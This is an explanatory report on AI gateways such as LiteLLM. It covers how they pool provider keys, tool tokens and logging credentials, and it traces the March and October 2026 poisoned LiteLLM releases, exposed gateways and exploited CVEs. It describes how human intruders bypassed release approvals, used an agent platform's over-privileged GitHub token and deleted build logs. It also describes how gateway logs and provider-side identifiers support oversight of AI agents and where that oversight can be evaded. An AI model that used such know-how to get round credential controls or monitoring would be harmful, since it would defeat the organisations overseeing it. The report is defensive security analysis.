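# AI gateways and pooled credentials: the risk to model weights and oversight

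## What is an AI gateway, and why does it hold so many keys?

An AI gateway is software that sits between a company's applications and the AI models they use. *AI Gateways Reviews and Ratings*, a product directory from the market research firm Gartner, defines it as an intermediary that gives an organisation one central point for securing, governing and observing its AI use. Engineers also call it an LLM router or LLM proxy. An LLM (large language model) is the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude.

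Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models over the internet. A customer's program sends each request with a secret called a provider key, which the provider uses to identify the account to bill. A firm with one application and one provider can keep the key inside the application, but a firm with hundreds of applications and several providers ends up with many copies. In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, an account of the gateway they built at PayPal, Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) call this "credential sprawl", where long-lived keys are spread across applications and nobody has a central place to revoke them or a reliable way to tell which person initiated a call. A gateway solves the problem by moving the provider keys out of the applications and into one system.

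### One request, there and back

Suppose a customer-service application needs a model to summarise a complaint. *Life of a Request*, part of the manual for the widely used open-source gateway LiteLLM, describes, in order, the steps that follow. Most other gateways work similarly.

The application sends the text of the complaint with a virtual key, a substitute secret that the gateway's administrator has issued to that application or team. Only the gateway accepts this key. The connection to the gateway is encrypted, but *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gateway ends that encrypted session and opens a separate one to the provider, so the whole exchange is in plain text inside the gateway. An ordinary gateway needs to read at least some of it. At PayPal, for instance, the body of the request contains the name of the model that the application wants.

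LiteLLM next checks the virtual key. It looks for the key in fast temporary memory and, if it is not there, in a database that it opens with a password. It then confirms that the key has money left in its budget and counts the request against per-minute limits for the key, the user, the team and the whole server.

The gateway then chooses a deployment (a particular model at a particular provider), rewrites the request in that provider's format, replaces the application's secret with the provider key, and sends the request over the second encrypted connection. The application never receives the provider key. PayPal's gateway fetches its provider credentials from a separate secret store while it runs, and records which person or application each use was for.

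The provider recognises its key, charges the account, runs the model and returns the answer. If the call fails, LiteLLM tries another deployment of the same model, then any alternatives the administrator has listed, so a single request can use keys for more than one provider.

The model's answer also passes through the gateway in plain text. With an AI agent, a program in which a model works through a task by using tools, the answer can include tool calls as well as text, such as instructions to run a command or query a customer database. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) lists prompts, tool calls, credentials and responses as the material accessible to whoever operates the gateway. The credentials can include secrets that the gateway was never meant to store, such as a password that a developer pasted into a prompt.

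Once the application has its answer, LiteLLM saves the cost in its database and sends a record of the exchange to any logging services the administrator has connected, each of which has its own login.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, and a gateway can carry that traffic too. LiteLLM's *MCP Non-OAuth Authentication* describes two separate logins. The agent logs in to the gateway, usually with a LiteLLM key, and the gateway then logs in to the tool with a credential from its own configuration. The gateway does not pass the agent's key on to the tool, and the agent does not need the tool's credential.

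### What each secret opens

A gateway that uses all of these functions ends up with at least seven kinds of secret.

| Secret | What it opens |
|---|---|
| Provider key | Paid use of one provider's models, on the owner's account |
| Virtual key | The models and budget that the gateway allows to one application or team; no use anywhere else |
| Master key | The gateway's administration: its settings and its other keys |
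| Cloud credential | Models that a cloud company hosts, plus any storage, secret store or machine that the same identity may use |
| MCP tool token | The connected tool, such as a code repository or a ticket system, with whatever rights the token carries |
| Database password | Records of keys, teams and spending, and stored provider credentials in encrypted form |
| Logging credential | The logging service, to write records and sometimes to read old ones |

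The master key gives the most access inside the gateway. According to LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys*, the administrator uses it to create and block virtual keys. Virtual keys usually give less access, but for management functions each one takes on the role of the user who owns it. A virtual key that belongs to an administrator can therefore create and change other keys unless someone has restricted it.

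Some of these secrets also protect others. LiteLLM encrypts the provider credentials in its database with a dedicated key, but if the administrator has not set one, it uses the master key, according to LiteLLM's *Adding LLM Credentials*. The same secret then controls the gateway and decrypts its provider keys. The sample in LiteLLM's *YAML configuration* is one short file that relies on default provider credentials, the keys for a logging service and the master key.

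A company can keep its provider keys in a separate secret store, and LiteLLM works with those of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and HashiCorp. This gets the keys out of configuration files, but the gateway then needs a credential for the store, and it still has to hold a provider key in memory while using it.

The tool tokens have the least to do with AI. LiteLLM's *MCP OAuth* gives as examples GitHub, where programmers keep source code, and the ticket system Jira. OAuth is the standard behind the screens that ask a user to let one service act on their behalf in another. In the interactive version, the gateway stores a secret that identifies it to the tool and a separate token for each user who has clicked "allow", so a large company's gateway could hold hundreds of employees' tokens. In some alternatives, the caller supplies its own token and the gateway only passes it along.

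Some logging credentials give access to much more than others. LiteLLM's *Logging* lists about a dozen destinations, including the specialist service Langfuse, the monitoring company Datadog and the storage services of the large clouds. A Langfuse key gives access to a Langfuse project, but the Amazon credential a gateway needs to write logs to Amazon's storage may give access to other things too, depending on how carefully someone set its permissions.

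Security engineers use the term "credential concentration" for storing many secrets for many services in one system. That system's "blast radius" is everything an intruder can reach after breaking into it. Sasidharan and colleagues favour this design but acknowledge that it "concentrates risk". Attackers illustrated that risk when they poisoned LiteLLM's releases in March and October 2026.

### Libraries, gateways, hosted routers and orchestration layers

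The same translation between providers can happen in several places, and the place decides who has the keys.

The simplest form of this software is a library, code that a programmer builds into one application. LiteLLM reached most developers' machines as either a library or a gateway, since the project supplies both.

According to LiteLLM's notes for contributors, the gateway uses the library to make every call to a provider, and adds logins, rate limits, budgets and routing. An application that uses only the library keeps its own provider keys, so a break-in there exposes only that application's secrets.

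A company can run its own gateway to serve many applications from one place. LiteLLM's gateway is the usual open-source example, while PayPal wrote its own, Cosmos, after trying an off-the-shelf product. A company that runs its own gateway keeps its keys and traffic on machines it controls, but it has to patch and guard those machines.

With a hosted router, such as OpenRouter or Cloudflare's AI Gateway, an outside company does that work, and its systems handle the customer's prompts and answers. *AI Gateway now gives you access to your favorite AI models* (Chen, Kankani and Malden, August 2025) described two arrangements at Cloudflare. Customers could deposit their own provider keys in Cloudflare's secret store, or buy credits from Cloudflare and use more than 350 models from six providers without opening an account at any of them. Customers who buy credits have no provider keys to lose,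 but they depend on the router company's security.

An orchestration layer, such as n8n or Flowise, runs agents or chains of model calls rather than just forwarding requests, and it stores the credentials they need for models and tools. Orchestration layers and gateways can overlap. For example, Workato's *Model Gateway* is a gateway inside an automation platform, where applications present access keys and the platform keeps the provider credentials.

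### Why organisations adopt them

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) gives the standard reasons for using a gateway: a single interface in place of each vendor's own, load balancing and central billing. Without a common interface, companies would have to change their applications every time they switched models, and they rarely stay with one. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, a 2026 analysis of data from more than a thousand of the company's customers, found that over 70% of organisations used three or more models.

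Failover, the automatic switch to another model when one is unavailable, addresses a common problem. Datadog found that 5% of model calls in February 2026 returned an error, 60% of them because the calls exceeded a provider's rate limit. In March, 2% of calls returned an error, and rate limits caused almost a third of those errors, or nearly 8.4 million failed calls.

Budgets and central records appeal more to managers. PayPal can cap what each person spends on a given family of models, and its gateway records usage and cost even for requests that it blocks or that break off halfway. For some uses, it also scans prompts for personal and payment data before they leave the company. In a test of the basic request path, the gateway added a median delay of only 4 milliseconds.

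It is harder to tell how common gateways have become. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), a report from the cloud-security company Wiz, estimates that LiteLLM is present in about one-third of cloud environments. That estimate rests on Wiz's own data, and LiteLLM is both a library and a gateway, so the share of companies that route their traffic through it may well be lower. Gartner (2026) expects organisations to spend $251 million on AI gateways in 2026 and $429 million in 2027, though spending is a poor measure of how widely free software is used. In a longer-range forecast, which the security vendor Lasso quotes in its *Gartner® Market Guide for AI Gateway*, Gartner predicts that 70% of software teams building "multimodal" applications will use gateways by 2028, up from 25% in 2025.

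The best figure for orchestration comes from Datadog, which reports that the share of organisations using agent frameworks rose from just over 9% in early 2025 to almost 18% a year later. This category includes n8n and Flowise as well as programming libraries such as LangChain. Datadog acknowledges that its customers use cloud services more than companies in general do, so the true shares are probably lower.

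By September 2026, PayPal's gateway served more than 12,000 developers and handled roughly 200 billion tokens a day across more than 100 models. Tokens are the word fragments that providers use to measure text.

### Weights, inference access and oversight

A trained model is one or more files of numbers, called model weights, that training has adjusted. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without its developer, who can no longer cut off access or watch for misuse.

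A provider key gives inference access, which is the ability to send a model requests and receive answers. This is much less than access to the weights, which stay on the provider's machines. A thief who steals a key can run up the owner's bill, a practice known as LLMjacking, but the provider can cancel the key, leaving the thief with only the answers already received. Some gateways send requests to models whose weights are on servers owned by the company running the gateway. PayPal runs several models this way, but they are open-weight models, whose developers have already published the weights.

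Oversight means the ways people find out what AI systems and their users are doing, so that they can step in. Three kinds matter here, and a gateway affects each differently.

The deployer, the company that puts a model to use, has its own logs. A gateway is a convenient source for them because so much traffic passes through it. The logging pipeline carries the records from the gateway to the people or programs that review them. Langfuse, known for logging, launched a gateway in November 2026 and advertised that it showed every model call, who made it and what it cost. LiteLLM can send full prompts and answers to a logging service, or leave them out and record only details such as cost. Those details are enough for accounting, but a reviewer could not use them to find out what an agent had written.

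Provider-side monitoring is a model provider's checks for misuse on its own servers. Pooling makes these checks harder because many people's requests may arrive under one account. According to LiteLLM's manual, many providers use an end-user identifier to detect abuse and trace it to a person. The calling application sets that identifier, so it can also change it. LiteLLM can overwrite the identifier with a fixed code for the virtual key behind the request, but this option is off by default, and some providers never receive the identifier.

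The last kind is an AI lab's monitoring of its own internal agents, which write code or run experiments for the lab's staff. These agents may work close to systems that customers can't access, possibly including those that store weights, and the lab relies on records of their actions to notice when one misbehaves. A break-in at a customer's gateway would not reach those records, but one at a gateway the lab used for its own agents might.

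## What happened when LiteLLM's releases were poisoned in 2026?

In 2026 attackers twice published versions of LiteLLM that stole secrets from the computers that installed them. Security engineers call this a supply-chain compromise, because the attacker's code reaches its victims inside software they trust. In March the attackers used a stolen publishing token. In October they took over LiteLLM's release process, starting with a master key that the company had accidentally exposed in May and never cancelled.

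Programmers usually get LiteLLM from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public library of Python code. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, reports that LiteLLM had more than 95 million downloads a month at the time of the March attack. The post also calls gateway libraries unusually valuable targets because of the keys they hold.

### The March release

Before the March attack on LiteLLM, attackers had compromised Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known security flaws. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline, a series of automated steps that test and publish its releases on temporary machines. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the company believes the attack began with the compromised scanner.

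A scanner in a build pipeline can often reach the pipeline's secrets, and LiteLLM's pipeline could publish to PyPI. LiteLLM first suspected that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. PyPI's security team later concluded that the attackers had uploaded the releases with an API token stolen through Trivy, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch user forum. Such a token lets a program publish without anyone logging in, so a maintainer's password and second login step don't stop a thief who has it.

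At 10:39 UTC on 24 March the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and soon afterwards 1.82.8, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. They did not change the public source code on GitHub, so anyone who inspected it would have found nothing wrong.

FutureSearch, an AI company that uses LiteLLM, says one of its engineers was the first to flag the release. PyPI quarantined the two versions after about 40 minutes, which stopped new downloads. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted both versions by 16:00 UTC. LiteLLM warned that anyone who had installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 might be affected.

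The two versions took cloud credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with database passwords and SSH keys, which engineers use to log in to servers. They also took tokens for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, and environment variables, the settings a computer passes to its programs, where many developers keep their provider keys. The Mozilla.ai post also lists cryptocurrency wallets. Most of these secrets have nothing to do with AI, so a developer who had installed LiteLLM for a small experiment could have exposed the login to an employer's whole cloud account.

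Some victims may not have known that they used LiteLLM, because agent frameworks, MCP servers and orchestration tools often include it as a component. If one of these tools required LiteLLM without specifying a version, installing the tool during those 40 minutes downloaded the newest release from PyPI, which was poisoned.

Many companies run LiteLLM's gateway from a Docker image, which is a packaged copy of a program with everything it needs to run. Users of the official image were safe. It specifies exact versions of its components, a practice called pinning, and did not rely on the poisoned packages. LiteLLM's hosted service and copies installed from the source code on GitHub were also safe. Companies that built their own images during the attack without pinning LiteLLM were not safe.

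This probably spared many of the shared gateways that hold a whole company's provider keys. If so, the losses fell mainly on developers' computers and build machines, which is also where most of the evidence about victims comes from.

### How many organisations did it affect?

Large estimates of the exposure appeared five months later, on 17 August, when *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the releases "may have exposed" credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. On 21 August, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack* described terabytes of leaked data online.

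The security company CloudSEK reported over 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines. Hudson Rock, another security company, described an archive of 433,909 files, including 118,829 dumps from build machines, and linked the material to 2,488 business domains.

CloudSEK's figure of 434,000 pipelines is very probably a count of files, because it matches Hudson Rock's file count rounded to the nearest thousand. Only 27% of those files, or 118,829, came from build machines. Even that number is likely to be too high for pipelines, because a busy pipeline runs many times a day and each run could leave a separate dump. On average there are about 48 dumps for each business domain.

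The similar totals also suggest that both companies examined the same archive, so they aren't two independent estimates. The figure of about 2,500 organisations is more reliable than the pipeline figure, though counting domains is an imperfect way to count organisations. A large company can own several domains, and a domain in a stolen file may belong to a customer or supplier of the company it was stolen from.

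It is also doubtful that all the material came through LiteLLM. The attackers had also poisoned Trivy, which ran on other companies' build machines. Programmers download LiteLLM about 95 million times a month, or about 88,000 times in an average 40 minutes, including downloads by everyone who had pinned an older, safe version. The archive contains more build-machine dumps than that. This comparison isn't conclusive, because one infected machine could have produced several dumps and late morning in Europe is a busy time for builds.

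The age of the leaked keys matters more in practice than their exact number. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that some still worked. LiteLLM had told affected users in March to replace every secret on the machines concerned, and the FBI issued an advisory in July.

Investigators have linked the March campaign to a hacking group called TeamPCP. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members. At least one company, Mercor, acknowledged a breach connected with the March release. Mercor supplies training data to AI labs.

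### The release controls LiteLLM added

LiteLLM stopped all releases after the March attack, replaced its maintainers' credentials and hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, to examine how it built and published its software. It also compared the published files of earlier releases, back to version 1.78.0, with the public source code. On 30 March it released version 1.83.0 through a rebuilt pipeline.

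The new pipeline ran security scans in isolated environments, so a compromised scanner could no longer reach the publishing secrets. LiteLLM also moved its releases to a separate repository (a store of a project's code and its history) and stopped keeping long-lived credentials for publishing. PyPI's alternative to such credentials, Trusted Publishing, recognises a particular build pipeline and gives it a credential that soon expires.

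From version 1.83.0, LiteLLM also digitally signed its Docker images, which lets users check that an image came from LiteLLM and that nobody has altered it since. Releases also normally needed two approvals, one from an authorised engineer, who started the process, and one from a special account locked to a physical device in the company's office.

These measures were sensible responses to what had gone wrong. A stolen publishing token would now soon expire, and a fake image uploaded from outside would lack the right signature. LiteLLM also hired the security company Veria Labs to audit the gateway and started paying outsiders to report flaws, with supply-chain problems in the highest category.

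LiteLLM says it published an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report on 8 September. In this type of report, an outside auditor assesses a firm's security controls over a period of months. By then, a valid master key for one of LiteLLM's internal systems had been held by someone unknown, or at least available to anyone, for more than three months.

### An exposed key that nobody cancelled

LiteLLM published its account of the October attack two days after it happened. In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026) trace the attack to 27 May, when someone added a configuration file to one of the company's public GitHub repositories. The file contained the master key for the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental orchestration layer that LiteLLM used to run its own AI agents.

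Staff noticed the mistake quickly, overwrote the change and identified the exposed keys as needing to be revoked, or cancelled so that they no longer work. But nobody revoked the master key. It kept working for another 136 days, so anyone who had copied it before the change was overwritten could still use it during that time.

On 10 October an intruder used it to enter the agent platform. The platform's agents wrote code and proposed changes to LiteLLM's repositories, which required a GitHub token. The platform stored this token for them, as a gateway would.

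The token gave the agent much more access than it needed. An agent that proposes changes needs permission to submit them to particular repositories, and the usual practice is to give it a separate account with only that permission. LiteLLM had instead used an unrestricted token from the account of the owner of its GitHub organisation, so the intruder could read and change every repository the company had. The intruder could also bypass GitHub's second login check, which normally protects an owner's most sensitive actions, because GitHub had issued the token after the owner passed that check.

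According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the intruder used LiteLLM's build system just after 22:00 UTC on the same day to collect more secrets, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers with permission to maintain the project. The intruder deleted the records of those build runs minutes later.

The intruder also got into several other internal systems and searched them for more keys. Jensen and Wang say this search was mainly for "upstream inference API tokens", meaning the provider keys that give paid access to AI models. This is the best public evidence of what the intruder wanted, since someone with control of LiteLLM's code could have looked for customer records or trade secrets first.

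In its early updates, LiteLLM said it thought the intruder had found a developer's GitHub token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server that was open to the internet. It corrected this on 23 October, but articles written in the first two days may still repeat the old explanation.

### The morning of 21 October

The intruder waited eleven days before publishing anything. The table combines the times from Jensen and Wang with those from The Hacker News.

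| Time (UTC), 21 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The intruder overrides protections on LiteLLM's release system and points it to a lookalike copy of the project |
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Poisoned Docker images appear on two public registries |
| 11:53 | The intruder deletes records of the release |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
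| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff become aware of the release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the version |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the Docker images |

An outsider found the problem within half an hour, but nearly another hour passed before LiteLLM's staff knew about it. It was not yet six in the morning in California, and the Docker images stayed up longer than the PyPI package because the company had to wake the people who could remove them. The poisoned version was available on PyPI for 104 minutes, more than twice as long as in March, and the images were available for over two and a half hours.

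The new release controls slowed the intruder down at one point. The intruder first tried to redirect the release system through the normal approval process, but failed because few people could approve changes there. The intruder then used the owner's token to switch the restrictions off. Jensen and Wang call this the "noisier" approach because it leaves conspicuous entries in the audit log, GitHub's record of administrative actions.

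As a final safeguard, LiteLLM normally required releases to go through the account locked to a device in the office. Earlier that week, it had temporarily relaxed this rule so that it could publish more often and send bug fixes to older versions. Any engineer could now start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The intruder had tokens from two engineers, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

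LiteLLM was releasing software rapidly that autumn. It advertised 583 bug fixes in its September update to users and another 426 in its October update, which came out two days after the attack. It is unclear whether the intruder knew about the relaxed rule and waited for it.

Jensen and Wang argue that the rule made little difference, because someone with an owner's token could have relaxed or removed it anyway. The intruder had used that token an hour earlier to remove other restrictions, which supports their argument. Still, because the rule was already relaxed, the intruder could skip a step that would have left another trace. Jensen and Wang themselves think the intruder used the engineers' tokens to avoid attention in the audit log.

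LiteLLM says in its later posts that the rest of the pipeline then worked as designed, building, signing and publishing the malicious version. A signature proves which pipeline produced a file, so it didn't protect customers once the intruder controlled the pipeline. A user who checked the image before running it would presumably have seen a valid signature. The short-lived publishing credentials didn't help either, because the intruder didn't need to steal one.

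### What the October release took

The October release stole more kinds of secrets than the March one. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026), which summarises an analysis by the security company SafeDep, lists SSH keys, build pipeline secrets, passwords saved in web browsers, tokens for AI coding tools, and credentials for Docker, Kubernetes and the three big cloud companies. It also lists the provider keys in a LiteLLM gateway's database. Neither LiteLLM's account of the March release nor the Mozilla.ai post mentions that database.

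This time the official Docker images were poisoned too. The intruder's version appeared under four tags, including "latest" and "main-stable", so a company that asked for the stable edition that morning got malware. Gateways that had been safe in March now put their pooled keys at risk if they fetched a new image while the poisoned ones were available. Customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise release were not affected.

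Socket, a company that monitors software packages, published its warning, *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026), at 13:41 UTC. PyPI had already quarantined the package, but the poisoned Docker images were still available. It too listed AI provider keys among the stolen material, alongside cloud credentials and developer secrets.

LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed version 1.107.0 on a machine with an internet connection to assume their credentials had been stolen, and to replace every password and key the machine could reach. For a shared gateway, that could mean replacing the keys for each provider, the tokens for each connected tool and the logins for the logging services all at once, while other teams' applications depended on them.

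### Downloads, stolen accounts and confirmed victims

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the poisoned package, according to Martin. At the rate Mozilla.ai gave for March, people would have downloaded roughly 229,000 copies of all versions in the same 104 minutes. If that rate still held in October, about one in five downloads was of the poisoned version, which would mean that a large minority of installations take whatever version is newest.

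Martin also writes that the attack is "believed to have hit tens of thousands of users", but the number of downloads doesn't show how many users were affected. A single build pipeline can download a package dozens of times a day, and security companies and mirror sites automatically collect copies of new releases. But the package count also leaves out anyone who ran a poisoned Docker image, and one copy of an image might serve an entire company. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many organisations lost credentials.

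The evidence of how the attacker used the stolen credentials is firmer. At around 16:10 UTC, about four and a half hours after the upload, someone was trying stolen Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials to see which of Amazon's AI models the accounts could use. LiteLLM had removed the last images less than two hours earlier. A company that waited until the next day to change its keys would have been too late to prevent this.

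Wiz said the activity matched LLMjacking. An AWS credential can give access to much more than models, so the early check for models suggests they were a priority for the attacker. But checking what an account can do is only the first stage of LLMjacking, and Wiz's finding doesn't establish how much the attacker later used the models or what that use cost anyone.

As of 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release, and none appears to have done so by early December. Few may have been badly hurt, but it is too early to conclude that from the lack of confirmations. Companies often have little reason to announce a stolen provider key that they have already replaced, and the scale of the March losses only became public after five months.

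### How LiteLLM responded in October

LiteLLM's emergency measures were much broader in October than in March. It locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident was safe. It then treated every key and token it owned as copied by the intruder and began revoking them all, including those for outside vendors' platforms. Jensen and Wang call the incident a "strong illustration" of the danger of not replacing a key that may have leaked.

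On 23 October the company also replaced the key it used to sign its Docker images. From 15 November it used keyless signing, in which the build pipeline proves its identity for each release, so LiteLLM has no permanent signing key to lose. This makes it harder for an outsider to forge a signature. An intruder inside the pipeline could still get a valid one, as happened in October, so the protection depends on who can change the pipeline.

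In a post on 30 October, LiteLLM acknowledged that its work after March had not prevented the second attack. In early November it announced a new release schedule and a trial of a long-term support version, which would receive fixes without frequent new features. These changes could reduce the pressure that led it to relax the approval rule.

LiteLLM also opened a private registry on 12 November, where customers get fixes for the most severe flaws before the public does. LiteLLM argues that attackers can now use AI agents to work out a flaw from the published fix before most users have upgraded. It still promises to release every fix publicly, but users without access to the registry will wait longer for the most important ones. Later that month the security company Trail of Bits finished reviewing LiteLLM's code under a programme it runs with OpenAI. LiteLLM said it would publish the resulting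 fixes over the following three to four weeks. They concern flaws in the software itself, which an attacker could use against a gateway that is already running.

### Why the second attack got past the repairs

LiteLLM spent the months after March securing the process that publishes its source code to PyPI. The October intruder got in through an experimental agent platform that seemed unrelated to releases. The platform mattered only because it stored a token that could be used to change everything else, including the release system and its safeguards.

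The October attack shows the risk of concentrating credentials. In March the attackers had stolen one secret, which only let them publish on PyPI. In October the first secret gave them access to a system that held a more useful one, which led to the engineers' tokens and then to other internal systems. Compromising the agent platform exposed the whole company and, through its releases, potentially every customer who updated that morning.

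The platform and LiteLLM's gateway product both keep many credentials for other services behind a master key. A gateway with an owner-level GitHub token among its tool credentials would have had the same weakness. But the platform was not the gateway product, so the attack doesn't prove that gateways are easy to break into.

Either of two ordinary precautions would probably have stopped the attack. LiteLLM had already found the exposed master key and decided to revoke it, but had not followed through. If it had revoked the key in May, the intruder could not have used it in October. If the platform's token had allowed agents only to propose changes, one of LiteLLM's engineers would have had to accept any malicious code the intruder submitted.

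No one has publicly identified the October intruder or linked the attack to TeamPCP. The two attacks took many of the same secrets, but public evidence of a particular interest in AI exists only for the October attack. The intruder searched LiteLLM's own systems mainly for provider keys, and within hours of the release someone was testing LiteLLM customers' cloud accounts for access to models.

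## How exposed are the gateways that organisations run themselves?

If a gateway's server is reachable from the internet, an attacker can try to break in and steal its keys without having to poison a release. Security companies have scanned these servers for weak settings and set up decoys to see who attacks them.

### Wiz's scan of 3,074 gateways

In February 2026 Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* reports that 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the default master key. Of these, 191 required no login, and the other 103 required a login but used the example master key from LiteLLM's quickstart guides. When Wiz published the results in September, Shriki added that a gateway with no login gave every visitor administrator access, a default that LiteLLM has since changed.

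The example key may remain a problem longer than most of the programming errors. According to Wiz, LiteLLM still shipped it with two common installation methods, so a developer who follows the guide without changing the key sets up a gateway that anyone can administer.

The 9.6% figure counts installations, not companies, and doesn't show how much each one held. Some were probably forgotten tests connected to a single, nearly empty account. A few may not have been gateways, since security companies run decoys that look like badly configured LiteLLM servers, and a scan could easily count one as real.

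Outside scans can't detect gateways behind a firewall, which are probably the majority if LiteLLM is as common in cloud environments as Wiz estimates. Their settings could be safer than those of public gateways, because a company that hides its gateway may be careful in other ways. They could also be less safe if staff trust the firewall and leave the example key in place. The firewall keeps strangers out, but an employee, or an intruder who has already broken into another machine on the network, could use the example key on a private gateway as easily as on a public one.

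The 9.6% figure probably understates the problem for public gateways. Wiz confirmed that hundreds of them also had a flaw that let outsiders bypass one of LiteLLM's login checks, even if the master key had been changed.

### The flaws disclosed in 2026

Each publicly disclosed flaw gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a shared international catalogue. At least nine flaws in LiteLLM received CVE numbers in 2026. Some let a stranger skip the login, some gave an ordinary user an administrator's powers, and others let a logged-in user run code on the server. The table shows five of them.

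| Flaw | Who could use it | What it gave them | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-59822 | Anyone who could reach the gateway | Use of tools connected through MCP | 1.84.0 |
| CVE-2026-35029 | Any user, even with read-only access | The gateway's settings, and through them its server | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Any user | Provider keys | 1.83.9 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Any user | The ability to run commands on the server | 1.83.7 |
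| CVE-2026-59821 | Administrators | Full control of the server | Patch available |

The first is the login flaw that Wiz found on hundreds of public gateways. LiteLLM checks logins for MCP traffic separately, and Bitsight's *CVE-2026-59822 Details* explains that before version 1.84.0 this check could let in a request without a valid key. An intruder could then query a connected database or read a company's code, depending on which tools the administrator had opened to every user. LiteLLM's manual recommends opening low-risk tools, such as calendars and internal knowledge bases, to every user, so the harm would have varied a lot between companies.

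Flaws that give users too much power matter most at companies where many people have accounts, because a single careless or dishonest account holder could expose the system. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three more of these flaws (CVE-2026-47101, CVE-2026-47102 and CVE-2026-40217), which together let a user with the lowest default rights become an administrator and then run code on the server. Obsidian rated the combination 9.9 out of 10 for severity.

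The last flaw in the table is in a feature that lets LiteLLM administrators write their own guardrails, small programs that check prompts and answers. The gateway ran these programs with full rights over the machine. This is less alarming if only trusted staff are administrators, but anybody could be an administrator on the 294 gateways that Wiz found open.

### From the gateway to the cloud account

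Many gateways run on a rented cloud machine that has its own identity, which it uses to call the models its cloud company hosts. Someone who controls the machine can usually act under that identity. Shriki describes a second way to get the identity's credentials, through an ordinary forwarding feature that any administrator can use. The feature doesn't count as a vulnerability, so it has no CVE number and LiteLLM has not fixed it. A fully updated gateway with the default master key therefore still puts its cloud account at risk. What an intruder can then do depends on the permissions the owner gave the machine, which can include creating new accounts.

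On 12 June the security company Darktrace detected a compromised server named LiteLLM-Proxy, which carried traffic to Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026) reports that the server had downloaded a program that mines cryptocurrency and was contacting mining systems. ThreatCluster's *Cryptomining Attack Exploits AI Gateway Vulnerabilities in AWS* adds that someone then tried to create new users in the cloud account. The intruder probably got in by guessing passwords for the server's remote login, which more secure LiteLLM code would not have prevented.

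### The flaws reported in mid-October

On 13 October, eight days before the second poisoned release, the security company Check Point published its findings on two LiteLLM flaws, CVE-2026-35029 and CVE-2026-59823. Woollacott (2026), in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, explains that the first let a user with minimal rights read files on the server, replace the administrators' login with their own and install malware. The second let an attacker redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and steal the provider keys they contained.

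Fixes for both flaws were already available. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, gives 1.83.9 as the first version with both. The more serious flaw had been fixed months before the October headlines. OSV (2026), a public database of software flaws, records that LiteLLM fixed it in version 1.83.0, released on 30 March after the first supply-chain attack. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in LiteLLM* (2026) had listed it as patched by 7 April.

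Attackers had also found the hole. Zenity, a company that runs decoy AI systems, recorded a campaign targeting it that 01net's *New research exposes how threat actors are hijacking AI infrastructure* calls "highly coordinated". According to OSV, no change of settings closes the hole, so owners of older gateways had to update or give fewer people keys.

Updating also carried a risk that month. A company that read the warnings, waited a week and then downloaded the latest release on the morning of 21 October could have installed the poisoned version.

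### Which flaws have attackers used?

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, catalogues flaws once it has evidence that attackers are using them. It added three LiteLLM flaws in under four months. The first, CVE-2026-42208, let attackers read and possibly change the gateway's database, which holds encrypted provider credentials. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reported in May that attackers had begun using this flaw within days of its publication.

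CISA then added CVE-2026-42271, a flaw in LiteLLM, to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 8 June (*CVE-2026-42271 LiteLLM added to KEV*, 2026). Exploiting the flaw normally requires a login, but attackers could bypass this where a web component called Starlette was also out of date. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that outside researchers have linked this combination to Qilin, a ransomware group. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA listed both the Starlette flaw and the MCP login flaw on 2 September.

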